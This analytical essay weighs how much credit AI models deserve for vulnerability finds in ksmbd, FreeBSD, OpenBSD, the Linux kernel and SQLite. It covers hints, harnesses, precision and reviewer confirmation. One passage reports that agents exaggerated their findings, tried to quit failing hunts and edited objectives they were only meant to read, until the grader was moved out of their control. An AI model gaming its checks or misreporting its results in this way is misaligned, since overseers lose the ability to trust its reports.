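When the agents were told only the bug type, the total reward for the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. This suggests that the type is a useful hint, but the total reward is a poor measure of how many flaws they found. Much of the increase could come from several agents finding the same high-reward flaw. The agents also missed a lot, since they repaired flaws worth $69,508 when they were given the details and only had to fix them.

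Zhang and colleagues point out that the catalogue has fewer than 1,000 types, so software could try them all, replacing this part of the expert's help with computing time. This approach works in BountyBench because a program checks whether each attack succeeds, but Heelan had to check reports himself. If he had asked about ten bug types instead of one, and o3 had made 28 false reports per 100 runs for each type, 8 of his 288 reports would have correctly identified the Kerberos bug.

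*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on websites, gives hints about a bug's location separately from hints about its type. At the lowest hint level, the agent knows only the site's address. It then learns which pages contain vulnerabilities, and at the highest level it also learns the type of each. Researchers could do the same with source code by first naming the faulty file and then the type of bug.

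### Handing over the right function

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, narrowed the code much further than Heelan had. In April 2026, Anthropic presented several old flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, including one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, extracted the functions that contained these two flaws and gave them to eight small or cheap models. Each model answered a single query without tools.

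All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The vulnerable function copies data from the network into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the data's length. Fort had also told the models that the length came from the incoming packet, which an attacker controls, so they only had to notice that the check was missing.

The OpenBSD flaw is harder because it depends on how numbers wrap around when they become too large. One model worked out the whole flaw, another worked out part of it, and a third labeled the code "robust". Fort says his queries often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

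After a reader raised the question, Fort also tested whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. In 20 out of 20 runs on the faulty function, they reported the flaw. On the repaired function, they still reported one in 13 of 19 runs:

| Model | Runs that correctly called the repaired code safe |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 |
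| GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 each |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 |

This considerably weakens the first result, because a model that reports a flaw in both versions has not shown that it can tell faulty code from safe code. Even the perfect score is weak evidence, since a model that was wrong half the time would still pass all three runs one time in eight.

The most common mistake was to argue that the length could be negative and so slip past the new check. In FreeBSD this number can't be negative, but the line that says so is in another file, which the models did not have. Narrowing the code can therefore also remove evidence that it is safe. (A careful model could still have got it right, because the way the check compares the numbers would have caught a negative length too.)

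*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a reply to Fort on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his models were told which code to read and which classes of bug to consider. Someone who supplies the right function has already done the search. Fort accepts that his results are an "upper bound" on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he argues that a good harness would pick out such functions itself, so the system around the model matters more than the model, a claim that AISLE's business depends on.

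A harness could send every function to the model instead of choosing which ones to send, but false reports would then be the main problem. Suppose one function in 100 has a flaw, and the model always finds it but also wrongly reports a flaw in 68% of the others, as in Fort's test. Someone would have to read about 68 reports to find the correct one. The real number could be much lower, because the model may make fewer false reports about ordinary functions than about one that had a serious flaw until recently.

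In *System Over Model*, AISLE later answered the objection with a scanner that it says found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside attempt by clearbluejar to repeat this with two small models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, and clearbluejar revised that impression only after a re-run. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, also credits the harness more than the model.

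### Handing over the right file

Vidoc Security, which also sells a tool for finding vulnerabilities, gave the models it tested less help than Fort did. According to Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, people chose the file, and the model under test divided it into chunks. A separate agent examined each chunk and could open other files to check suspected vulnerabilities. In the published instructions, Vidoc asked for real vulnerabilities without naming a type. For FreeBSD, the faulty function was in chunk 30 of 42.

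| Program with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | Partial | Partial |

A stronger model can evidently find a flaw in some cases when given a whole file. The OpenBSD results also show that the outcome depends heavily on the particular model and flaw. GPT-5.4 missed a flaw that a much smaller model had explained when Fort gave it the right function and perhaps a hint.

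The partial result on wolfSSL shows a different limit. In one run, the model found the right place and reported a missing check, but it incorrectly identified that check as a comparison of two lengths. The actual flaw was that the program accepted an unsuitable method for a given type of key. Narrowing the file further would not have helped much, but explaining how the keys work might have.

Vidoc doesn't say how many false reports came from the other chunks, or what the models reported about the repaired files. Its experiment also can't be combined with Fort's to measure the effect of narrowing, because the models, tools and instructions all differ. Heelan's comparison of one handler with all of them measures that effect more cleanly, but it covers only one bug.

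### Explaining the flaw

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations using 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from kernelCTF, the programme in which Lee had studied the kernel's cryptographic code. The agent received the fix for each vulnerability, including the developers' commit message, and had to make the unpatched kernel crash. It could read the source code and run the kernel in a virtual machine with KASAN enabled to detect memory errors.

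The team then removed one kind of support at a time. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws each model reproduced:

| Set-up | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 56 | 47 |
| Full set-up, second attempt | 52 | Not run |
| Without commit messages | 39 | 36 |
| Without general advice on method | 50 | 46 |
| Without the debugger | 55 | 47 |

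The commit messages made the biggest difference. Codex Max reproduced 23 flaws only with the message and 6 only without it. If the messages had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Removing the messages also lowered the success rate most where they were informative. The rate didn't fall for the 13 flaws whose messages didn't mention a bug, but it fell by 19 percentage points when the message mentioned one, and by 25 points when it also described how to trigger the bug (only eight flaws).

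The general advice told the agent to form theories, test them and avoid hasty conclusions. Results dropped only slightly without it, and the drop could be due to chance. This suggests that Heelan's facts about ksmbd were more useful to o3 than the similar advice in his system prompt. However, Pu and colleagues counted crashes, not the false reports that his advice was meant to prevent.

This is the best test of what an explanation adds on its own, since the agent had the same changed lines of code with and without the commit message. However, a commit message explains a particular flaw, while Heelan's description of ksmbd explained the program in general. None of these experiments measures the separate effect of a general description.

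Clues can also mislead. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that the agents never reproduced, and attributed eight of the failures to mistaken or incomplete analysis of the cause. In one case, the fix and its message both pointed to one kind of object. The agent tried to make the kernel use such an object after freeing it, but the flaw affected a related object that neither mentioned.

### Why races remain difficult

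The agents did much worse on race conditions than on other flaws, even when given the fix. Codex at medium effort reproduced 20.8% of the race conditions and 55.3% of the other flaws. For Codex Max, the figures were 29.2% and 64.5%.

Use-after-free bugs were a separate difficulty. The following results include double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice:

| Type of flaw | Codex Max | Codex, medium effort |
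|---|---|---|
| Access outside an array or buffer, no race | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Use-after-free or double free, no race | 36 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Use-after-free or double free, with a race | 6 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

The logoff bug in ksmbd belongs in the last row. These results show how hard it is to confirm such a bug automatically. A harness that discarded every report it couldn't turn into a crash would have lost 16 of the 22 real flaws in that row with Codex Max, and 18 with the other model. The results don't show how often a model would discover such a bug, because the agents had to trigger it at the right moment, whereas o3 only had to notice it in the code.

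The losses would presumably have been greater without the fix as a guide. For bugs like this, an expert who can check an argument by reading the code is therefore harder to replace than one who only names a bug type. Newer models may do better than the two in this study.

### Repeating the search for Copy Fail

Black & White Path's *DeepSeek + Claude Code Reproduce CVE‑2026‑31431 Linux ‘Copy Fail’ Privilege Escalation*, a condensed republication of a first-hand account, describes an attempt to find Copy Fail again with other models. The experimenter gave six models about 68,000 lines of the kernel's cryptographic code and nearly the same hint that Xint Code had received. All six stopped at the same point. They treated the output area as containing only memory meant for output and didn't check whether parts of a file could end up there.

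One of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eventually found the flaw after four rounds of questions:

1. With the original hint and twelve general rules for auditing code, it correctly reported that all writes went to the output area, but it didn't check what that area contained.
2. When the experimenter asked it to look again, without saying where, it admitted that it couldn't find a way to write to a file.
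3. When he asked whether the output area always consisted of new memory, it read the code for AF_ALG and found that it did not.
4. After a reminder that it had left a related routine unchecked, it opened the code for authencesn and found the faulty write.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reviewed DeepSeek's answers and asked the decisive questions. Claude had already studied Theori's explanation of the flaw, so its questions led DeepSeek to the two facts that the original prompt had left out. The success in round four is therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have found alone. A drawback of the twelve rules was that DeepSeek claimed to have checked a file it had not opened.

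The six failures are weak evidence that Lee's observation was not enough by itself and that Xint Code contributed a good deal. The account doesn't include the number of runs per model, and none of the models had Xint Code's harness. If each model ran once with an 8% chance of success, o3's rate on the Kerberos bug, all six would fail about 61% of the time.

Antiy asserts that an AI system could not have made Lee's observation unaided, but offers no test of this claim. A convincing test would need several dozen runs of Xint Code with the observation and several dozen without it.

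## Can software choose the code instead of an expert?

Heelan knew where his bug was when he chose the code to give o3. Other researchers have since left more of the choice to software, using it to list suspicious places, go through every file in turn, look for repeats of a mistake developers had already fixed, or plan a whole search. How far this replaces an expert depends on what a person still had to decide and who checked the results.

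### A list of suspicious places in ksmbd

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. For a calendar program, a static analyser could list every line that deletes an appointment with every later line that displays one. Most of these pairs would be harmless because the two lines deal with different appointments, so somebody has to check the list.

Caleb Gross, writing as noperator, in *slice*, describes a tool that leaves this work to language models. In 2025 he used it to look for the Kerberos bug again. Heelan's smaller input had 3,300 lines, whereas Slice started with the whole ksmbd directory, 26,400 lines in 58 files, and narrowed it down in four stages:

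| Stage | Possible bugs left |
|---|---|
| Search for objects that ksmbd frees and may use later | 1,722 |
| Limit on the number of function calls between the two places | 217 |
| Quick check by GPT-5 mini | 9 |
| Closer analysis by GPT-5 | 1 |

The first stage uses CodeQL, a static analyser from GitHub that turns source code into a searchable database. Its ready-made searches for use-after-free bugs found nothing, so Gross wrote a much looser search and accepted that most of its results would be wrong. Slice then dropped every case that exceeded a call depth of 3, the same limit Heelan had used.

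For each of the remaining 217 cases, GPT-5 mini received the code of the functions involved and had to answer two simple questions: can the program get from the place where it frees the object to the place where it uses one, and is it the same object? GPT-5 then examined the nine cases that passed in more detail, including whether an attacker could exploit them, and only the Kerberos bug was left.

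That run took about seven minutes and cost $3.39. Slice found the bug in all of ten consecutive runs, which cost an average of $3.35 each. One run also produced a second report, which Gross had not reviewed when he published his results. At least 10 of the 11 reports were therefore correct, compared with 8 of 36 in Heelan's runs on the session-setup code.

This is a large improvement, but its cause is unclear because Gross changed both the method and the model, using GPT-5 instead of the older o3. The method probably helped, because the queries were much smaller. GPT-5 mini received about 1,800 tokens for each case and a question about two particular places, while o3 had to find a bug somewhere in 27,000 tokens. Separating the two effects would require running Slice with o3 or giving Heelan's original prompt to GPT-5.

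Gross also already knew which bug he was looking for. He chose the directory, the bug type and the call depth, and he loosened his CodeQL search until it caught a use-after-free that spans two functions. He could then check that the Kerberos bug was among the 1,722 results. Someone looking for an unknown bug can't make that check, so they can't tell when a search is loose enough.

The logoff bug gives some idea of how Slice performs on a bug its author was not targeting. The code that Gross examined almost certainly contained this bug, because the kernel developers fixed it after the Kerberos bug, but none of the ten runs reported it. A likely reason is that Slice follows function calls from the place where the program frees an object. That rule made Slice very reliable on the Kerberos bug, but in the logoff bug a different thread uses the object, so following the calls would probably miss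 that use.

Slice automated Heelan's choice of functions but still relied on his choice of ksmbd and the bug type. Each new bug type needs its own search and instructions. Gross lists automatically choosing promising parts of a large program as future work.

### Every file in the kernel

Another option is to search all the code instead of selecting part of it. Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, reports on a conference talk by Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who did this with the Linux kernel. His short script started Claude Code once for each file in the kernel. In the prompt, he told the agent that it was taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players look for flaws that the organisers have planted. He gave it the file as a hint and asked for the most serious vulnerability.

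The file is only a starting point, since the agent can open others. Varying it mainly keeps the runs from finding the same bug, which agents with identical instructions tend to do. Carlini named only the program. He didn't name a bug type or explain how any part of the kernel works, so these finds were not expert-directed.

Carlini's prompt implies that every file has a flaw, although most presumably have none. Heelan, by contrast, told o3 that it was better to report nothing than to report a false flaw. Carlini's wording probably makes the agent more persistent, but it also encourages false reports, which someone has to remove later.

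The flaw Carlini presented in his talk is in the kernel's server for NFS, another protocol for sharing files over a network. The server stores its latest reply to certain requests in case a client asks again. In 2003, a developer set aside 112 bytes for this, enough for the largest reply he was dealing with, and noted that he would add requests for file locks soon. When the server refuses a lock, its reply includes an identifier for the lock's current holder. The identifier can be up to 1,024 bytes long, so the whole reply can reach 1,056 bytes, and the server wrote all of it into the 112-byte space.

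Carlini picked this bug as an example because nobody would find it by looking for a common pattern. Finding it required knowing that such long identifiers are legal in NFS and that a second client's request makes the server send one back. An expert on NFS could have supplied both facts as context, but the model worked without that help.

Lynch searched the kernel's records and found five vulnerabilities that Carlini had fixed or reported. One was the NFS flaw, two were in ksmbd, one was in io_uring, which programs use for fast input and output, and one was in futex, which they use to make threads wait. Carlini also had "several hundred crashes" that he hadn't had time to check, and he didn't want to send the maintainers unchecked reports.

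The loop therefore saved Carlini the work of choosing code but left him with many crashes to triage. If there were 300 and each took an hour, he would need seven or eight working weeks. We can't calculate precision from the five known flaws, because nobody knows how many of the remaining crashes are real or how many are the same bug.

InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* includes a comment by Lynch that in his own, similar work with the same model, fewer than 20% of the reports were false. That rate would be very good, but it is one user's impression. InfoQ also quotes Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, who says that a second round of model runs often discards false reports because it cannot reproduce them. Carlini's backlog suggests that people still had considerable work to do.

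The model made a large difference. Carlini found the bugs with Claude Opus 4.6. When he tried Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which were six to eight months old at the time, he found only a small fraction of them. Lynch gives no figures, but this comparison is cleaner than the one between Slice and Heelan's runs because Carlini was trying to reproduce his own results. It suggests that searching every file became practical mainly because models got better at working without hints.

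### One fixed bug and its repeats

The Big Sleep team gave its agent a past commit and let it look anywhere in SQLite. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, tied the search much more closely to the original bug. Their system, BugStone, looks for places where kernel developers have repeated a particular mistake:

1. BugStone starts with a commit that fixed a bug and adds the whole function around the fix.
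2. A language model turns the fix into a short rule about how to use a certain function correctly.
3. A static analyser lists the places in the kernel that call this function.
4. A language model judges whether each place breaks the rule.
5. A person reviews the places that the model has flagged.

For example, a 2016 fix concerned create_singlethread_workqueue, which sets up a queue for tasks. The function returns NULL if the machine is short of memory, and the calling code has to check for that. BugStone found 197 places that call the function and flagged ten. The researchers confirmed that four of the ten broke the rule, and three of those had the same kind of bug as the one fixed in 2016.

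Software can also write the rule. Wu and colleagues tested this on 770 pairs of code, each with a faulty version and its repaired version. A model got a pair right only if it called the first faulty and the second safe, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for Meta's Llama 4:

| What the model received besides the code | Pairs it got right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.3% |
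| An earlier fix for the same kind of bug | 63.9% |
| A rule written by an expert | 72.8% |
| A rule that software had derived from an earlier fix | 79.1% |

Five of the six models did better with the software's rule than with the expert's. The rule itself was indispensable, however. With nothing but the code, only two of the six beat random guessing. (All six were models from 2025 or earlier, and Carlini's results suggest that newer ones depend less on such a clue.)

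In the search of the whole kernel, people still decided which mistakes to look for. Wu and colleagues read 1,910 past fixes and extracted 119 rules. A model then summarised another 1.06 million kernel changes, software grouped similar summaries, and the researchers derived 34 rules from the largest groups. Eighteen of these were already among the 119, so the total was 135. The six people who did the manual work had six to thirty years of security experience.

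With these rules, BugStone collected 148,664 places in the kernel and flagged 22,568 of them. The researchers checked a random sample of 400 flagged places and confirmed 246, a precision of 61.5%. Given the sample size, the true precision is probably between 57% and 66%, so roughly 14,000 of the flagged places likely break a rule.

This is far below the 92.2% precision that BugStone achieved with the same model on the 770 pairs. Most of the drop has a simple explanation, which is that the pairs contained as much faulty code as sound code and the kernel doesn't. In the test, the model flagged 85.8% of the faulty versions. Together with the precision, this implies that it also flagged about 7.3% of the repaired ones. In the kernel, it flagged 15.2% of all places. If it made mistakes at the same rates there, the share q of places that were faulty follows from

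0.858q + 0.073(1 − q) = 0.152

This gives a q of about 10%. The expected precision is then

0.858 × 0.10 / 0.152 ≈ 57%

which is close to what the researchers found, so the model need not have performed any worse on the kernel.

Most of the 246 confirmed cases are also much less serious than the flaws in the main cases. Twenty-two could make the kernel use an invalid address, 80 waste memory or other resources, and 85 mix up number types. The rest include code that just runs more slowly than it should. Some violations do no harm. Kernel developers told the researchers they had left out certain checks on purpose, in code that runs only while a module starts up and is unlikely to fail.

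BugStone analyzes one function at a time, so it cannot find a use-after-free that involves several functions or threads, such as the Kerberos bug or the logoff bug. It replaces an expert well for simple, common mistakes, provided a developer has already fixed the same mistake once.

### Agents that plan the search

Slice and BugStone follow fixed steps, while newer harnesses let agents decide what to examine next. *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* (Manizada, 2026) describes a team of agents that organises its own search. Within a few months, the agents had found more than 20 vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers in programs such as Docker, OpenSSL and MySQL.

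Two of them, CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433, were in ksmbd. A client can pack several operations into one request, and the first can use up nearly all the memory for the reply. ksmbd did not properly check whether there was still room for the next result, so it could write past the end of that memory. Manizada considers these quite ordinary bugs that only needed an expert's focused attention, which used to be scarce.

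A modified version of Qwen 3.5 27B, a small model, found both flaws after the harness had searched ksmbd for a couple of days and checked its reports with a verifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster in the same harness. A longer search can therefore sometimes let a weaker model find the same flaws as a stronger one, at least if someone has narrowed the code first.

Manizada had narrowed the search to ksmbd, whose 26,400 lines are about 0.06% of the 43 million lines in the kernel's source tree. The agents planned their search only within ksmbd. It was also an obvious choice by 2026, since Heelan had shown a year earlier that a model could find flaws there.

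The agents could not be trusted to judge their own success either. Manizada writes that every leading model eventually exaggerated its findings or tried to get out of a hunt that was going badly. Some changed the hunt's written objectives, which they were only supposed to read. He moved the objectives where the agents could not edit them and kept the grader, which decides whether a finding counts, outside their control.

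Anthropic had its model choose the files as well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that resembles Carlini's loop but starts with a ranking. Claude first scores every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines a few constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. A separate agent then examines each file, starting with the highest scores.

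Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment with the program and its source code. The agent receives a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." It can form a theory, run the program to test it, and try again. Another agent then judges from the report whether the bug is "real and interesting", which filters out genuine flaws that hardly matter.

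The ranking imitates how people often pick a target, and it saves money. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, or about $20 each, and produced several dozen findings in addition to a 27-year-old flaw. At that price, one run per file in a 50,000-file project would cost about $1 million. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

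A ranking of this kind could place vulnerable files too low if they look harmless. Big Sleep's first SQLite bug was in an extension that lists whole numbers, and a model might not have ranked that extension near the top. One could test this by checking how the model scores files that contained flaws people have already fixed.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found nearly all of its vulnerabilities "without any human steering", including several in the Linux kernel. This is believable if steering means only intervention after the agents start. People still chose the projects and the number of runs, and built the agents' set-up. They also concentrated on memory errors, partly because they had long experience with them and partly because tools such as AddressSanitizer can confirm them. These decisions narrow a search far less than Lee's observation did for Copy Fail.

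### The ksmbd entry in Anthropic's records

Besides the gap in the logoff handler, Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with finding a flaw in how ksmbd agrees on message sizes with a client. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV* (2026), ksmbd treated a size as a signed number, so a very large value counted as negative and passed a check meant to limit it. The entry dates the discovery to 14 February 2026 and the report to 16 February. The kernel developers had a fix in place a week later.

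The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but the entry is a poor source on how anyone found it. According to the entry, Anthropic sent a proof of concept with the report, but the flaw has "not yet been dynamically reproduced". No outside firm has rated its severity. Lynch lists what appears to be the same fix among the bugs that Carlini found with Opus 4.6, so it isn't certain which model found the flaw.

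To make such entries easier to trust, Anthropic first publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of a finding's details and later releases the details so that anyone can check that they match. Here the details contain no description or location, and the title is "nsfd one", perhaps a misspelling of nfsd, the kernel's NFS server. The hash therefore shows that Anthropic had recorded a serious Linux flaw by May, but not that it was this one.

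The entry also doesn't include the reason the model was looking at ksmbd. Ksmbd may have scored high in the ranking because it reads data from the network, or a person may have directed the model to it.

### What outside reviewers have confirmed

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for all the flaws that its models have found in open-source programs. Six outside security firms review a part of them. The totals on 2 November 2026 were:

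| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviews by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixes | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, slightly more than the 90.6% for an earlier group in May. This is far above any rate that Heelan saw with o3. Some searches have had even higher rates. Carlini and colleagues write that Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs they had reported in its Firefox browser, and that they had not yet found a false positive in the video library FFmpeg. In both cases, they could check the errors with AddressSanitizer.

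However, the firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from the security company Echo that these were unlikely to be a random selection. If Anthropic sent the most convincing findings first, the rate mainly describes those. Precision across all candidates would be 16% if none of the other 31,590 is real, and 99% if all of them are. Schneier similarly argues in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that without the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, one can't tell whether the published examples are typical.

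A valid finding is also not always useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% include bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after it discovered that many were duplicates of its own. Thousands of agents searching the same programs separately can easily find the same bugs, and duplicate reports take up maintainers' time even if every report is correct.

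Severity is harder for the models to judge than validity. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases, but the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Maintainers can be stricter. In May, Echo looked at 27 flaws with CVE identifiers and found that Mythos Preview had overstated the severity of 13. The model rated one flaw in Temporal Server critical, reporting that an attacker could control other users' tasks. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password.

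An expert who knows how people use the program would probably have caught this mistake before sending the report. A model that overestimates what an attacker can do will also rank the wrong files highly when choosing which code to examine.

Among the vulnerabilities with published CVE records in Anthropic's list, two are in the Linux kernel and none is in SQLite. Anthropic withholds the names of programs until it discloses the details, so the models may have found vulnerabilities in SQLite too. The overall rate of 94.2% therefore can't be broken down for either program, and it may be quite wrong for any one of the 680 projects it covers.

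### What the maintainers have noticed

Maintainers see reports from every model and every kind of user, so their experience is a useful check on what the companies publish. InfoQ quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel developers, who said in spring 2026 that "the world switched" about a month earlier and that the reports were now real. His colleague Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, which is at least a tenfold increase. He added that most were correct.

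On 17 May 2026, Richard Hipp, who created SQLite and still leads the project, announced a separate forum for bug reports from AI agents, fuzzers and similar tools, because the existing one was meant for human users (Hipp, 2026, *Forum split*). SQLite's *About This Forum* attributes the split to an "avalanche" of AI-generated reports, many of them of low quality or about insignificant problems in unusual situations.

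Some of the reports were nevertheless good enough to act on. SQLite 3.53.3, released on 26 June, fixed problems "mostly coming from AIs". Voss writes in *Six Bugs That Never Existed* that by August there were fewer reports and the problems in them had become "increasingly insignificant". Voss also found six CVE identifiers from 2026 for bugs that SQLite's developers could not reproduce and described as apparent AI hallucinations. A CVE identifier alone therefore does not prove that a model found a real flaw.

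The two projects may have had such different experiences because Tarreau was talking about a list for security problems, while anyone can post any kind of bug to SQLite's forum. SQLite probably also had fewer serious bugs left after so much testing, and if so, even a good model will produce many false or trivial reports.

SQLite's policy is to refuse code written by agents but to accept an agent's bug report if it includes a test case that reproduces the problem (Willison, 2026). The person or agent who sends the report therefore has to do the first part of the triage. This rule suits SQLite because a short query is often enough to show a bug.

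## How much credit does the model deserve?

Readers began disputing o3's share of the credit in the comments under Heelan's post. The post's title, "How I used o3 to find", presents Heelan as the finder and the model as his tool, but a later heading reads "o3 finds a 0-day".

### The case against crediting o3

A reader whom Heelan addresses as Ryan objected to the second wording. He argued that Heelan had technically made the discovery himself by reviewing the model's false reports. He also wasn't surprised that the new bug resembled the one in the test, because he believed language models only predict the next piece of text and understand nothing about code.

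The two bugs are similar. In both, ksmbd frees the user object while other code can still use it, and Heelan had asked o3 for exactly this type of bug. But he hadn't told o3 about the Kerberos bug, and the logoff bug requires a second connection that shares the session, which the Kerberos bug does not. The similarity helps explain why o3 reported on this object, but not how it worked out the race.

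Heelan had recently fixed a bug involving the same pointer as the bug o3 reported, which may have helped him more than it helped o3. A report about that pointer would have stood out to him among the false ones, and he could check it quickly. Someone who had tested o3 with an unrelated bug might have passed over the report.

Recognising the correct report also took work. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50. Nothing marked this report as better than the rest, so nobody knew it was correct until he had checked it.

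However, picking out the correct report from the incorrect ones does not make Heelan its author, even though he hadn't known the answer beforehand. The report contained the whole argument, and from it he learned of a weakness in his own earlier fix.

### Heelan's comparison with a fuzzer

Heelan replied that he had put "next to no thought" into whether models reason and only cared whether he could build useful things with them. He said readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve" wherever he had used it about o3. He would use the same language about a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine (a program that works out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of the code). He suggested treating a model's answers as samples that someone or something then has to check. Ryan was satisfied with this, but still thought it irresponsible to take all analysis away from people.

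The comparison with fuzzers is a good answer to the complaint about saying that o3 "found" the logoff bug. Security researchers routinely say that a fuzzer found a bug, although a person chose the program, set up the test and sorted the crashes, and nobody takes this to mean that the fuzzer understood the program.

The comparison with a fuzzer is less helpful for dividing the credit. A fuzzer's result comes with an input that makes the program fail, so confirming it takes little judgement. Heelan had to confirm o3's report by reasoning about the code, and he deserves more credit for that than someone who only reruns an input. But o3 had already explained the cause of the bug, which a fuzzer leaves a person to work out.

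### How many false reports are too many?

The argument came up again in 2026 over the NFS flaw that Carlini had found with Claude Code. Lynch's article about it, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, led to a thread on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers. A user called louwers complained that an experienced researcher had gone through hundreds of bogus bugs to find a couple of real ones, but the headline gave Claude Code the credit.

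Lynch replied that nobody knew how many of the reports were false, since even correct ones take a long time to check in a program as complex as the kernel. He asked how low the false-positive rate would have to be for louwers to consider Claude Code the main finder. Lynch agreed that the researcher would be doing the "heavy lifting" if only 1% of the reports were correct, but said Claude Code would essentially be finding everything if 95% were.

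Another user, bazzargh, objected that Carlini had said in his talk that he was still checking the hundreds of unreported bugs, not that they were bogus.

o3 is near the lower end of Lynch's standard, with a precision of 22% on the session-setup code and perhaps 2% on the input that contained the logoff bug. Anthropic's later findings are near the upper end if the reviewed ones, of which 94.2% were confirmed, are typical of the rest.

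There is probably no sharp boundary, because a false report matters only because of the work it causes. Suppose two tools each produce 100 reports, one of which is correct. The first tool includes a test with each report that a computer can run in a second, while the second includes an argument that takes an expert an hour to check. The tools are equally precise, but checking all of the second tool's reports takes an expert 100 hours. Another commenter in the Lobsters thread thought that even a list of 1,000 possible issues, most of them false, was manageable to sort through and much better than being told to look around the entire code base.

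Precision also doesn't measure the work a person did before the search. A model that is right 95% of the time deserves little credit for finding a flaw if an expert gave it the function containing the flaw, as Fort did with the FreeBSD flaw.

### Did Claude Code have to understand NFS?

Lynch wrote that finding the NFS flaw required the model to understand intricate details of the protocol. One commenter in the thread disagreed, arguing that a fuzzer could in principle expose the missing length check without any knowledge of NFS. Claude Code had drawn a diagram of the messages between the server and two clients. The commenter argued that Carlini needed this diagram to understand the flaw, and wrongly concluded that the model had needed it to find the flaw.

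Lynch answered that a fuzzer would have to produce the right sequence of requests from two clients at once, and he couldn't think of a way this would happen in practice. A commenter who researches fuzzing agreed that existing fuzzers would be unlikely to find the flaw, though a future one might.

Claude Code's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it found the flaw, since a model can find a flaw first and write the explanation afterwards. This doesn't make the find less impressive. The first commenter pointed out that if models can find such flaws from patterns in the code alone, they may be more capable than Carlini claims, because they would need less information about how people use a program.

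### What Heelan had missed

A good reason to give o3 substantial credit is that Heelan had not seen the logoff bug himself, although few people were better prepared to see it. He had used the sharing of sessions between connections in an earlier ksmbd bug. He had also reported a use-after-free in which ksmbd could free a session before it had finished adding a new connection to it. The Linux kernel's commit log dates the fix for that bug to 1 April 2025, and the fix for the logoff bug followed on 25 April. Within about a month, he reported one race between the end of a session and a second connection, wrote a fix that left another open, and learned of a third from o3.

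This makes it hard to argue that o3 only repeated what he already knew, because he had most of the information but hadn't connected it.

Still, missing the bug for a few weeks doesn't mean Heelan would never have found it. He doesn't say how closely he had examined the logoff handler before the experiment. If he had not reached it yet, he might have found the bug on his own a week later.

### Would anyone have found the flaws anyway?

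To judge how much credit a contributor deserves, one can ask whether anyone would have found the flaw at about the same time without that contributor. One can ask this about the expert, the model, and the particular tool, which another might have replaced. The question is more definite than arguments about the word "found", which are hard to settle.

It helps to set out first who did each part of the work:

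| Case | Target | Clue | Finding | Confirmation | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Google's team | Google's team: recent commits | Big Sleep | A crash in the harness; people judged the danger | Google; unknown how much of the agent's text it used |
| o3, 2025 | Heelan | Heelan: bug type and a description of ksmbd | o3 | Heelan, by reading the code | Heelan, with his own fix |
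| CVE-2025-6965 | Unknown | Google's threat analysts | Big Sleep; people's share unknown | Unknown | Google; author unknown |
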